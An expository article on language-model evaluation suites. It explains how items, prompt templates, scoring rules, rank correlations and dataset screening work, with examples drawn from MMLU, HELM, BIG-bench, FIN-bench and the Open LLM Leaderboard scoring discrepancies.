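# Evaluation suites that test many language models on many tasks with many prompts

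## What an evaluation suite is and how the results are laid out

An evaluation suite is a collection of datasets that researchers use to test language models under stated rules, reporting the results together. A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and generates a continuation. The same model may translate a letter, solve an equation and answer a question on contract law, and a good score on one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others. Suites therefore cover anywhere from a handful of tasks to a few hundred. AI companies, universities and government institutes run them, usually on several models to compare their scores.

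### The parts of a suite

The smallest part of a suite is the item, which is one question or problem together with a way to mark answers to it. For example, an item adapted from MMLU asks how many whole numbers there are from 25 to 100, counting both ends, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23 as options. The right answer is 76. MMLU is a test of school and professional knowledge that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. A dataset is a set of items, and a benchmark is a dataset that people use to compare models, with an agreed way of marking answers.

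To give a dataset item to a model, someone has to turn it into a prompt. They do this by writing a template, the fixed text and layout into which each item goes. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) defines a template as a string with placeholders for the inputs. The first prompt below follows the MMLU template, and the second follows an invented one.

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers)
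about high school mathematics.

How many whole numbers are there from 25 to 100,
counting both ends?
(A) 75 (B) 76 (C) 22 (D) 23
Answer:
```

```
Read the problem and choose the correct option.

Problem: How many whole numbers are there from 25 to 100,
counting both ends?
A. 75
B. 76
C. 22
D. 23
The correct option is
```

The scoring rule turns a model's output into a mark. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and took the most probable letter as its answer. Suppose the correct answer to an arithmetic question is B. With one prompt template, a model gives B a probability of 0.45 and A 0.30, so it earns a mark of 1. With another template, it gives B 0.38 and A 0.41, so it earns 0. A model's prompt sensitivity is the change in its score when the prompt changes but the task does not.

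Other scoring rules are applied to the text that the model writes. Exact matching, which Mizrahi and colleagues call somewhat strict but fair, compares that text with the correct answer string. For open-ended questions, whose answers can be phrased in many acceptable ways, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a second language model that judges whether the answer is right. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses one to check answers to a set of 1,000 hard questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

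Both prompts above ask for a letter. If the second had asked the model to reason at length and then write out the number, a change in the score could have come from the wording, the extra reasoning or the new scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore treats prompts as variants of one test only if the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring mode all stay the same.

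A prompt may also contain few-shot examples, which are solved items placed before the one the model has to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five per subject and gave every model the same ones. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, answered 43.9% of MMLU questions correctly with these examples and about 37.7% without them (the "zero-shot" condition). Guessing would give 25%. The six-point difference is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models in a ranking, so a score is hard to interpret without its test conditions.

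Usage of these words varies. MMLU is called a benchmark, but each of its 57 subjects can serve as a dataset of its own. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and "testing run" for everything a model is tested on. It adds that others often call the single set a benchmark and the whole activity an evaluation. "Suite" avoids the ambiguity because it means several datasets run and reported together.

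### The results as an array

Each mark in a suite belongs to one model, one dataset, one item and one prompt template, so the full results form an array with four axes. If y(m, d, i, p) is the mark of model m on item i of dataset d with template p, the model's usual percentage score on the dataset is the average of y over the items, with m, d and p held fixed.

The table below shows a small invented array of results for three models, two datasets of two items each, and two templates. A 1 means a correct answer.

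| Model and template | Maths item 1 | Maths item 2 | Law item 1 | Law item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, template 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model X, template 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model Y, template 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model Y, template 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model Z, template 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model Z, template 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three models answer four of their eight prompts correctly, so each has an overall score of 50%, but they behave very differently. Model X answers all the mathematics prompts correctly and none of the law prompts. Model Y answers every question correctly with the first template and none with the second. Model Z answers the first item of each dataset correctly and the second incorrectly, with either template. Averaging over any one axis loses some of this information.

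| Average over | What remains | What is lost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Items | A score for each model, dataset and template | Z's 50% in maths hides one item it always solves and one it never does |
| Templates | A success rate for each model on each item | Y shows 50% on every item, as if it were tossing a coin |
| Datasets | A score for each model and template | X's full marks in maths and zero in law become 50% |
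| Models | The difficulty of each item under each template | Which model did well |

The average over models is less common in published results, but it is useful to people who maintain a dataset, because an item that every model fails may be very hard or have a wrong recorded answer.

Real results fit this picture only roughly. Each item belongs to one dataset. The twelfth question of a law set has no counterpart in a mathematics set, so an analyst cannot meaningfully average "item 12" across datasets. Templates often belong to one dataset too, because a summary and a multiple-choice question need different instructions. Some measures also have no value for a single item. For example, one task in GLUE, an early suite, uses the Matthews correlation, which measures agreement between predicted and true labels over a whole set of answers.

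Many suites also need a fifth axis, for repeated runs, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. According to the International Network, some of this variation persists even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. One cause it gives is that the provider processes requests in batches. *Brittlebench* (2026) labels each mark by item, prompt change and run, then divides the total variance among these sources. Artificial Analysis repeats some of its tests three or five times and runs others once.

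The number of answers an evaluation suite needs is the product of the numbers of models, tasks, prompt templates per task and items per task. Mizrahi and colleagues ran 16 models on ten short language tasks, with about 240 templates and only 100 items per task, which makes about 3.84 million answers.

Few arrays have a result in every cell. Before Liang, Bommasani and colleagues ran the suite in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), the models in their study had results on an average of 17.9% of its core test settings, and some well-known models had no settings in common. They raised the average to 96.0% by running the models themselves. Gaps have returned with newer kinds of test, such as those for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. Only nine of the 54 models in the agent results that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examines appear in every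 benchmark. A plain average over an array with gaps can favour a model merely because it was not run on the hard tests.

### Comparing two rankings

Many readers of a suite care mainly about how the models rank. Analysts check whether changing the template alters the ranking by using rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings of the same models agree. Suppose four models score as follows on a dataset of 100 items.

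| Model | Template 1 | Rank | Template 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 81% | 1 | 74% | 3 |
| K | 80% | 2 | 76% | 1 |
| L | 79% | 3 | 75% | 2 |
| M | 40% | 4 | 35% | 4 |

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by counting the pairs of models that keep their order and the pairs that swap. Four models make six pairs. Here, four pairs keep their order under both templates, and two (J with K, and J with L) swap. When there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. That gives (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

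Spearman's rho uses how far each model moves in rank. It equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is a model's change in rank and n is the number of models. Here J moves two places and K and L move one each, so the squares add up to 6 and rho is 1 − 36/60, or 0.40. Rho also ranges from −1 to 1.

With more than two templates, Kendall's W conveniently summarizes the agreement among all the orderings in a single figure. If R is the sum of a model's ranks across the m templates, W is 12 times the total squared distance of the R values from their mean, divided by m²(n³ − n), where n is the number of models. In the example, the rank sums are 4, 3, 5 and 8, their mean is 5, and the squared distances total 14, so W is 168/240, or 0.70. W runs from 0 to 1, but with only two templates a value of 0.5 means no correlation, so the 0.70 indicates the same agreement as the rho of 0.40. With hundreds of templates,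 W is close to the average rho between pairs of them.

The example shows two weaknesses that all three statistics share. First, the correlation is low because of models that were nearly tied. The first three are within two points of each other, which is two questions out of 100. Second, every model lost between four and seven points under the second template, and a rank correlation does not measure that drop. Large reversals do occur in practice. Mizrahi and colleagues found a task on which GPT-3.5-Turbo came first of four OpenAI models under one wording and last under another with the same meaning. The same statistics can also compare datasets. The research group Epoch AI reports a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17.

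### How suites grew

For years, researchers usually tested a language system on a single dataset. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English sentence tasks and ranked systems by their unweighted average score across the tasks, although the test sets ranged from 146 to 391,000 items. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 on GLUE, against an estimated 87.1 for humans, and *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced GLUE with eight tasks chosen to be harder.

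In 2020, MMLU extended evaluation suites beyond language skills to knowledge, with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. BIG-bench followed in 2022 with over 200 tasks contributed by researchers. BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset, is still used, for example as one of three benchmarks in a statistical study of 22 frontier models by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. HELM, also from 2022, measured qualities such as fairness, toxicity and efficiency alongside accuracy on the same tasks.

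The composite indices of 2025 and 2026 mostly combine existing benchmarks. Epoch AI uses 41 for its Capabilities Index. Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index averages nine, grouped under knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and excludes MMLU. The items have also changed. In one of the nine benchmarks, each item is a piece of office work from a simulated project with thousands of source files, and the model may take up to 500 steps to finish it. The template for these items also describes the tools and working environment. This benchmark has 91 items, while MMLU has thousands.

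The number of templates grew separately from the number of tasks. Bach, Sanh and colleagues (2022) built *PromptSource*, a shared tool and collection of about 2,000 prompts for roughly 170 datasets, and encouraged contributors to write five to ten or more prompts for each dataset. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) used the collection in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* to train and test a model called T0. They reported the median score across all the prompts for a dataset and the spread of the middle half of those scores. Some prompts in the collection reverse the task, for example by asking for a document that fits a given summary. Sanh and colleagues left these out of the test because the scores would not have measured the original task.

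### What a suite is for

People run suites to answer different questions, and the choice of items, templates and averages depends on the question. NIST's draft guidance, opened for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, puts defining the objective before selecting any benchmark.

A company choosing which model to deploy needs test items that resemble its own work, and it can adjust the wording for each candidate. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that such a user compare models by their best-performing template, whereas a model developer may care more about how steady the score is across templates.

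To test whether a training method helped, researchers need to compare a model with and without it, giving both versions the same prompts and testing them on datasets that neither has trained on. Sanh and colleagues therefore kept four kinds of task out of T0's training. On all the held-out datasets, T0 did better than the same model without the extra training. It also matched or beat GPT-3, a model about 16 times its size, on nine of 11 datasets, but this comparison is looser because the published GPT-3 results come from one prompt per dataset.

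Measuring how fast the field is moving requires scores that stay comparable for years. But most single benchmarks saturate within years or even months, according to Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model on a common scale, the method behind Epoch AI's index.

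Governments and AI companies also use suites to judge what risks a model poses, such as helping with cyberattacks. For this they need to know the most the model can do, which a single fixed template may understate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows evaluators to revise their prompts between runs to find that upper limit, as long as they tune the prompts on different items from those they report. It also asks them to state whether the model's safeguards were on. It gives worst-case statistics as an example of a suitable measure for risk and reserves mean accuracy for typical performance.

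## Choosing what the suite covers

Nobody can test a language model on everything people might ask of it, so every suite is a selection. Its builders can list what they would like to test and then look for datasets to match, as in HELM, or they can gather tests that people already have or are willing to write and sort through them afterwards, as in BIG-bench.

### Two ways to collect tasks

Liang and colleagues began HELM with a list of possible scenarios, each a combination of a task, a domain and a language, such as answering questions about clinical notes in English. The domain covers the kind of text, who wrote it and when. For the tasks, they listed the standard ones in each subject area of ACL 2022, a large conference on language processing. They then removed tasks that did not suit models working only with English text, such as translation, and tasks that ordinary users never encounter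 directly, such as parsing sentences. Five tasks remained, and they added a category for miscellaneous text classification.

| Task | Core scenarios in HELM | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | NaturalQuestions (with and without a source text), NarrativeQA, QuAC, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU, BoolQ | 9 |
| Information retrieval | Two versions of MS MARCO | 2 |
| Summarisation | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | 2 |
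| Sentiment analysis | IMDB | 1 |
| Toxicity detection | CivilComments | 1 |
| Miscellaneous classification | RAFT | 1 |

The choice then depended partly on what was available. Liang and colleagues could not cover every pairing of task and domain, so they tried to cover tasks, domains and varieties of English separately. They admit that this can miss pairings that matter, such as detecting toxic language in text by marginalised groups. They had the engineering time for only one sentiment analysis dataset, and picked the IMDB film reviews because these came with altered reviews for testing robustness.

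They chose the metrics in a similar way, by collecting the qualities studied at AI conferences and keeping those they could measure without seeing inside a model. That left seven categories: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of the 16 scenarios and seven categories (87.5%). They used another 26 scenarios to test particular skills and risks, including reasoning, disinformation and the reproduction of copyrighted text.

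The main advantage of starting from a list is that the builders can say what is missing. Liang and colleagues list as gaps biomedical, financial, educational and customer-service text, languages other than English, and newer uses such as writing advertising copy. But a list includes only what its builders can think of. Liang and colleagues concede that people can conceive of some tasks only once models can do them, and the subject areas of a conference mostly reflect past research.

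Anyone could submit a task to BIG-bench. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), reviewers judged the submissions on ten criteria and accepted small tasks so that specialists could contribute without organising large-scale labelling. This process produced more than 200 tasks on very different subjects, so someone had to choose among them later.

*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the rules behind the best-known selection, BIG-Bench Hard. Its makers dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no scores from human raters, or a scoring rule other than multiple choice or exact match. They also dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater, which left 23 tasks. Only this last rule concerns difficulty. The others favour tasks that are large and easy to mark, so they exclude many of the small specialist tasks that open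 submission was supposed to attract. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a harder successor, reported that by early 2025 the best models had near-perfect scores on many of the 23 tasks.

### Validity

Someone has to screen the candidate datasets, however they were collected. Each should measure what its name describes and have a correct answer key. It should leave models room to improve, produce scores steady enough to compare, and add something to the datasets already chosen. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) includes several of these criteria in its checklist for programming tests.

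Construct validity is how far a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test traits, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly. "Reasoning" in a language model cannot be observed directly either.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences using keywords and a language model, then had 29 experts examine the 445 benchmarks that remained. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Builders took all their items from easily available sources in 12.3% of cases, and some of their items in another 27.0%. Evidence that the benchmark was valid appeared in 53.4% of cases, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

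Questions chosen for convenience can distort a test in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses the questions would not predict how models perform with larger numbers, where they do worse.

The percentages are approximate, because two experts who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference.

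Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as an example of how to check validity. To solve a problem, a model has to read it correctly, reason about it and do the arithmetic, and a wrong answer alone is not enough to identify which step failed. They suggest letting the model answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program evaluates, so that arithmetic mistakes would not affect the score. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that people who treat it as a test of logical reasoning need to explain the connection. Suite builders therefore have to decide what claim they want to make first, because a dataset can be valid for one claim and weak for a broader one.

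Some checks require reading the items, such as the check for content validity, which is whether the items cover all the important parts of the subject. *BenchBrowser* (2026) presents a search tool for finding items across many benchmarks that match a description of a use, so that a person can see which parts of that use have few items or none.

Other checks use scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematical reasoning, which has many tests, including MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024. If they all measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity). The scores should also be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

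### Errors in the answer key

A well-chosen test can still have wrong answers in its answer key. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects. The experts first judged whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether the answer key listed that option. They found errors in more than 9% of the sample. After adjusting for the different numbers of questions in each subject, Gema and colleagues estimated an error rate of 6.49% for the whole of MMLU.

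The questions contain several kinds of errors. One formal logic question treats (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two mean the same thing. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of its 100 sampled questions and a wrong recorded answer in about a third.

Wrong answer keys limit how high models can score. Ten leading models of 2024 scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on those without errors. Even the overall rate of faulty questions, 6.49%, matters once models do well, because those questions could account for most of the marks lost by a model that scores 90%.

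Gema and colleagues also argue that the errors change rankings, but their evidence for this is weaker. They report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology after they removed the faulty questions. But the old rank comes from a longer leaderboard, and the new one from the ten models alone, four of which tie for first. Only 43 of the sampled virology questions were free of errors, so the best and worst of the ten models are three questions apart. In another subject, human sexuality, an older version of GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43%. Something else about the two test runs must have differed, because removing bad questions could not cause such a drop unless more than 80% of the questions were faulty.

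### Screening tasks with purpose-built models

A suite builder needs scores from models to check headroom, noise and improvement. In *FIN-bench-v2*, Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025) trained five models for this purpose while building a Finnish suite. They had 23 candidate tasks, 12 from an earlier suite, FIN-bench, and 11 from elsewhere, many of them translations of English tests. Each model had 2.15 billion parameters, and they trained it on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used a different Finnish corpus for each of four models and only English for the fifth, as a control.

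Kytöniemi and colleagues tested the models at successive checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. On a useful task, scores should rise as training goes on, be clearly above chance, and rank the models fairly consistently. The team turned these expectations into four criteria.

| Criterion | How they calculated it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Spearman's rho between training step and score, averaged over training runs | at least 0.5 |
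| Low noise | Median of the last five scores minus the baseline score, divided by the standard deviation of those five scores, minus 3; then the median over five templates | above 0 |
| Better than chance | Best score of any model at any checkpoint minus the chance score, set to 0 if negative | at least 0 |
| Consistent order | Kendall's tau between the model rankings at neighbouring checkpoints, from the 15th onwards, averaged | at least 0.7 |

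The noise criterion requires the median score to be more than three standard deviations above the baseline. Suppose guessing gives a baseline of 25% and a model's median score is 31%. If its last five scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap is four standard deviations and the template passes. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, the gap is 2.4 standard deviations and the template fails.

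Two of the criteria are less strict than they appear. The third, as printed, cannot exclude any task, because the measure cannot fall below 0. Kytöniemi and colleagues describe a value of exactly 0 as unsuitable and mark one task format as failing, so they presumably required a value above 0. The fourth compares each checkpoint only with the next, so a ranking could drift far over the whole of training and still pass.

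Eleven of the 23 tasks were dropped. They include MMLU and GSM8K, two of the most widely used tests, along with ScaLA (linguistic acceptability) and XL-sum (summarisation). The other seven came from the old FIN-bench: arithmetic, cause and effect, empirical judgments, intent recognition, misconceptions, sentence ambiguity and paraphrase. Putting one or five solved examples in the prompt raised scores by only about 5%, which was not enough to keep these tasks in the suite.

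Most tasks came in two formats: multiple choice, with the options in the prompt, and cloze, where the model continues the text without seeing any options. Under a generous rule, both formats stayed in the suite if either passed. Belebele, a reading test, passed in cloze format, so its multiple-choice version stayed despite failing with zero, one and five examples. When Kytöniemi and colleagues later ran four larger models on that version, the average score varied from about 0.37 to 0.57 depending on the template.

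Models of this size, with this little training, were probably too weak to show steady progress on MMLU and GSM8K, so these results don't show that the tests are bad. By contrast, ScandiSent, a sentiment test, met all four criteria even though each of the four larger models scored above 0.92 on it. The procedure is good at finding tasks that track small models' progress during training, which was one of its aims, but it cannot show which tasks will distinguish between strong models. It also requires a lot of computation, as training the five models took about 15,000 hours of processor time.

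A ranking may also be stable for the wrong reason. The best of the five models had trained on text translated from English, and most of the tasks were translations too. Kytöniemi and colleagues suspect that the shared style of translated text inflated the model's scores, an effect that none of the four criteria would detect.

### Agreement with other benchmarks

The remaining check is whether a candidate dataset adds anything to those already in the suite. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues examine the usual method, which they call benchmark agreement testing, in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024). A builder takes the models scored on both the new benchmark and an established one, and calculates the correlation between the two sets of scores or rankings. If the correlation exceeds a threshold, often 0.7 or 0.8, the builder reports that the benchmarks agree.

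Using results for more than 40 benchmarks up to January 2024, Perlitz and colleagues found that the measured agreement between benchmarks depends heavily on choices that builders rarely explain. One is the reference benchmark. AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, had a Kendall's tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although both references are supposed to measure similar abilities. Another is the set of models. The tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models they included, and agreement was generally lower among models close together in rank. The choice of statistic matters too. Pearson's correlation of scores was about 0.2 higher than tau, so the same threshold is much easier to pass with Pearson's correlation.

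To test how well a benchmark agrees with others, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right* recommends using at least ten randomly chosen models and combining several reference benchmarks by averaging each model's win rate, the share of other models that it beats. It judges the benchmark's agreement with this combined reference by comparing it with other benchmarks' agreement, instead of using a fixed threshold. Together these steps cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

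Even a well-measured correlation between two benchmarks can be interpreted in different ways. Suppose a new reasoning test has a correlation of 0.9 with an established one. Someone who wants a cheaper replacement would take this as evidence that the new test is valid, while someone who wants to widen a suite would take it as a sign that the test is redundant. Both might be wrong, since strong models tend to do well at most things, and Perlitz and colleagues warn against mistaking this for two benchmarks measuring the same quality.

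*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* compares 89 benchmarks using 32 models. It found uniformly high correlations between benchmark scores, but only moderate similarity in meaning between the benchmarks' questions. A high correlation between two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence on its own that they measure the same ability, and it has to be compared with their correlations with tests of other abilities. If two mathematics tests correlate at 0.85 with each other and at 0.84 with a law test, the 0.85 is almost no evidence that they measure the same mathematical ability. It would be much stronger evidence if each correlated with the law test at only 0.40.

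Low agreement with other tests is just as ambiguous. The new test may measure something different, or its scores may be noisy. A builder can check for noise by splitting the test's items in half and comparing how the two halves rank the models. If the rankings differ widely, the scores are too noisy to be expected to match those of any other test. *Benchmark^2* (2026), a study of 15 benchmarks and 11 models, treats inconsistent rankings across benchmarks as a quality problem. Applied strictly, that standard would count against a reliable test that measures something the others miss.

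### Every selection is a weighting

In a plain average, a subject with more datasets counts for more. Nine of HELM's 16 core scenarios are question answering, so they would make up 56% of an average over scenarios, against about 6% for toxicity detection. The number of tests per subject can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 80% on every mathematics test and 60% on every law test, while model B scores 70% in mathematics and 80% in law. With one test of each, A averages 70% and B averages 75%, so B ranks first. With three mathematics tests and one law test, A ranks first, with 75% to B's 72.5%.

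The same thing happens inside a dataset, where it is harder to see. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a project that sorted 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks by content and found that benchmarks built for similar purposes differ in what they contain. Items can also be near-duplicates, which give a small topic extra weight in the score because models tend to perform similarly on questions with similar meanings. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) found that accounting for these correlations can change the rankings on major benchmarks.

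Screening again changes how much each subject counts, sometimes in ways the builders did not want. Kytöniemi and colleagues wanted to include mathematics in their Finnish suite, but GSM8K and the arithmetic task both failed the screening criteria, and none of the 12 tasks they kept tests mathematics. Explicit weights can later correct for having too many tests of one kind, but not for having no tests of a subject.

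## Running many models under the same conditions

Two laboratories can run the same model on the same dataset and report very different scores. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared published results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Llama 2 13B, a publicly downloadable model from Meta, scored from 48.8% to 67.6% in five sources. The differences came from how each laboratory ran the test, which some of the sources did not fully describe.

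### From template to answer

A run starts with a template, and laboratories write theirs differently. Some put "Question:" before the question and others put "Q:", and they label the options "A." or "(A)". Templates also differ in spacing, which is easy to miss. Most models use different tokens for a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space, so the "A" in the list of options may not be the same token as the "A" the model has to produce. Gu and colleagues put a space before each label so that the two match.

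Evaluations also differ in their few-shot examples. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, put 25 solved examples before each ARC-Challenge question, while the Llama 2 paper used none. The answers in the examples can matter as much as their number. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 70B Chat opinion survey questions, which have no right answer. When the prompt included a dummy example that ended in "Answer: C", the model's most likely first letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% for a plain instruction. OLMES, the standard proposed by Gu and colleagues, therefore fixes five hand-picked examples for each dataset and spreads their correct answers across the letters.

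Decoding settings control how the model picks its words and when it stops. They include the temperature, a limit on output length and strings that end the output. If the limit is too low, the output may be cut off before the model gives its answer. Many published results omit these settings. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, collected results in 31 formats and found that, on average, only 23% of the entries in a format gave the temperature and 23% gave the length limit. Even with identical settings, a different processor or batch size can change how numbers are rounded inside the model, which flips the answer when two options are almost tied.

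If the model writes text, a program has to find the answer in it, and the model can lose marks for its phrasing alone if the program gets this wrong. Wang and colleagues compared several ways to find the answers in replies to the survey questions. String matching classified 55% of replies correctly, while a small language model they trained for the task classified 99% correctly.

### Answer probabilities and generated text

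Two scoring methods can give a model opposite marks on the same item. Suppose a question asks how many whole numbers there are from 25 to 100, and the right answer is B, 76. After "Answer:", the model gives the word "Subtracting" a probability of 0.40, B 0.25, A 0.15, and C and D 0.05 each. A program that compares only the four letters picks B, so the model scores 1. If the program instead lets the model write, the model starts with its most likely word, writes "Subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75", and chooses A, so it scores 0.

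Comparing letters can reveal knowledge in a model that is bad at following an answer format, but no user would see the answer B. Marking the generated text is closer to judging what users get, but it also tests whether the model follows the format.

Wang and colleagues ran six chat models on MMLU to measure how often the two methods disagree. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the letter with the highest probability differed from the answer in the text on 51.4% of questions. Its accuracy was 41.0% by text and 34.9% by first letter. The accuracy gap is much smaller than the rate of disagreement because many disagreements replace one wrong answer with another, and others cancel out. The model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject, so it scored zero there by text, although the program could still read the most likely letter from its probabilities. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the methods disagreed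 on 10.2% of questions and the accuracies were almost equal. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a wider accuracy gap for another small model, Gemma 7B, which scored 30.2% by first letter and 50.8% by text.

These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and disagreement fell to 13.2% for the largest Llama 2 model. Evaluators of commercial models now often have to score the generated answer because many companies' interfaces, including the one for Claude 3, do not return token probabilities. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) scored generated letters for this reason. Reading the first letter also makes little sense for a model that reasons at length before it answers.

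A second form of probability scoring, which suits models early in training, uses the cloze format described in the previous section. It calculates the probability of each full answer as a continuation of the question. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so long answers tend to score lower, and laboratories correct for this in different ways. If P(a|q) is the probability of answer a after question q, some divide ln P(a|q) by the number of tokens in the answer and others by the number of characters. A third correction subtracts ln P(a|"Answer:"), the log-probability of the same answer without the question. This helps with rare phrases such as "Whirlpool bath", which a model is less likely to write than "Bathtub" whatever the question.

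Gu and colleagues tried these corrections on 15 models. Dividing by the number of characters gave all 15 their best scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation, but the third correction gave them their best scores on OpenBookQA, a science test, so no single correction suits every dataset.

The two formats also suit different models. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo scored no better than chance with lettered options until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze scores were already rising. Later in training, it scored higher with lettered options. The choice of format can be hard to spot in published results. For Llama 3 8B on "25-shot ARC-Challenge", Meta reported 78.6% using lettered options, while the Open LLM Leaderboard reported 60.2% under the same name using cloze.

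### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA 65B, the leaderboard's top model at the time, scored far lower on MMLU than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company tested eight models with three programs for running MMLU. The original program, by MMLU's creators, compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM's program had the model generate a letter. The leaderboard used a January 2023 version of EleutherAI's evaluation software, which compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together.

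| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower under the EleutherAI software, and Falcon 40B ranked first. The weakest models scored higher, rising from close to the 25% expected from guessing to about a third. No fixed correction could therefore convert one kind of score into another.

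The original program and HELM gave results within 2.4 points of each other for every model, although the original program compared the probabilities of the answer letters and HELM checked the text the model produced. Under HELM's method, a model gets no credit if its most likely next word is "Zygote" (Hugging Face's example), even if it ranks the right letter above the other three. Such cases were apparently rare here. Each prompt contained five solved examples that showed the model how to answer, whereas Wang and colleagues tested chat models without any.

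The large gap most likely came from scoring whole answers, but the templates also differed. The EleutherAI software left out the opening line that names the subject and put "Choices:" before the options, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the template from that of the scoring rule. A volunteer later rewrote that part of the software to follow the original program, and the scores then matched.

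### Identical prompts or each model's best

HELM was an early attempt to avoid such discrepancies by running all the models in one place. Earlier results had large gaps, and even when two models had been tested on the same dataset, the methods could differ. On HellaSwag, some developers had trained their models on the task first, while others had only prompted them. Liang and colleagues gave 30 models from 12 organisations the same prompts with five examples, and raised average coverage of the core scenarios from 17.9% to 96.0%. Technical problems with particular models account for the remaining 4%. The project took 4,939 runs, each of one model on one scenario, and used about 12.2 billion tokens in 17.4 million queries. Fees for the commercial models came to $38,001, and the open models took about 19,500 hours of GPU time.

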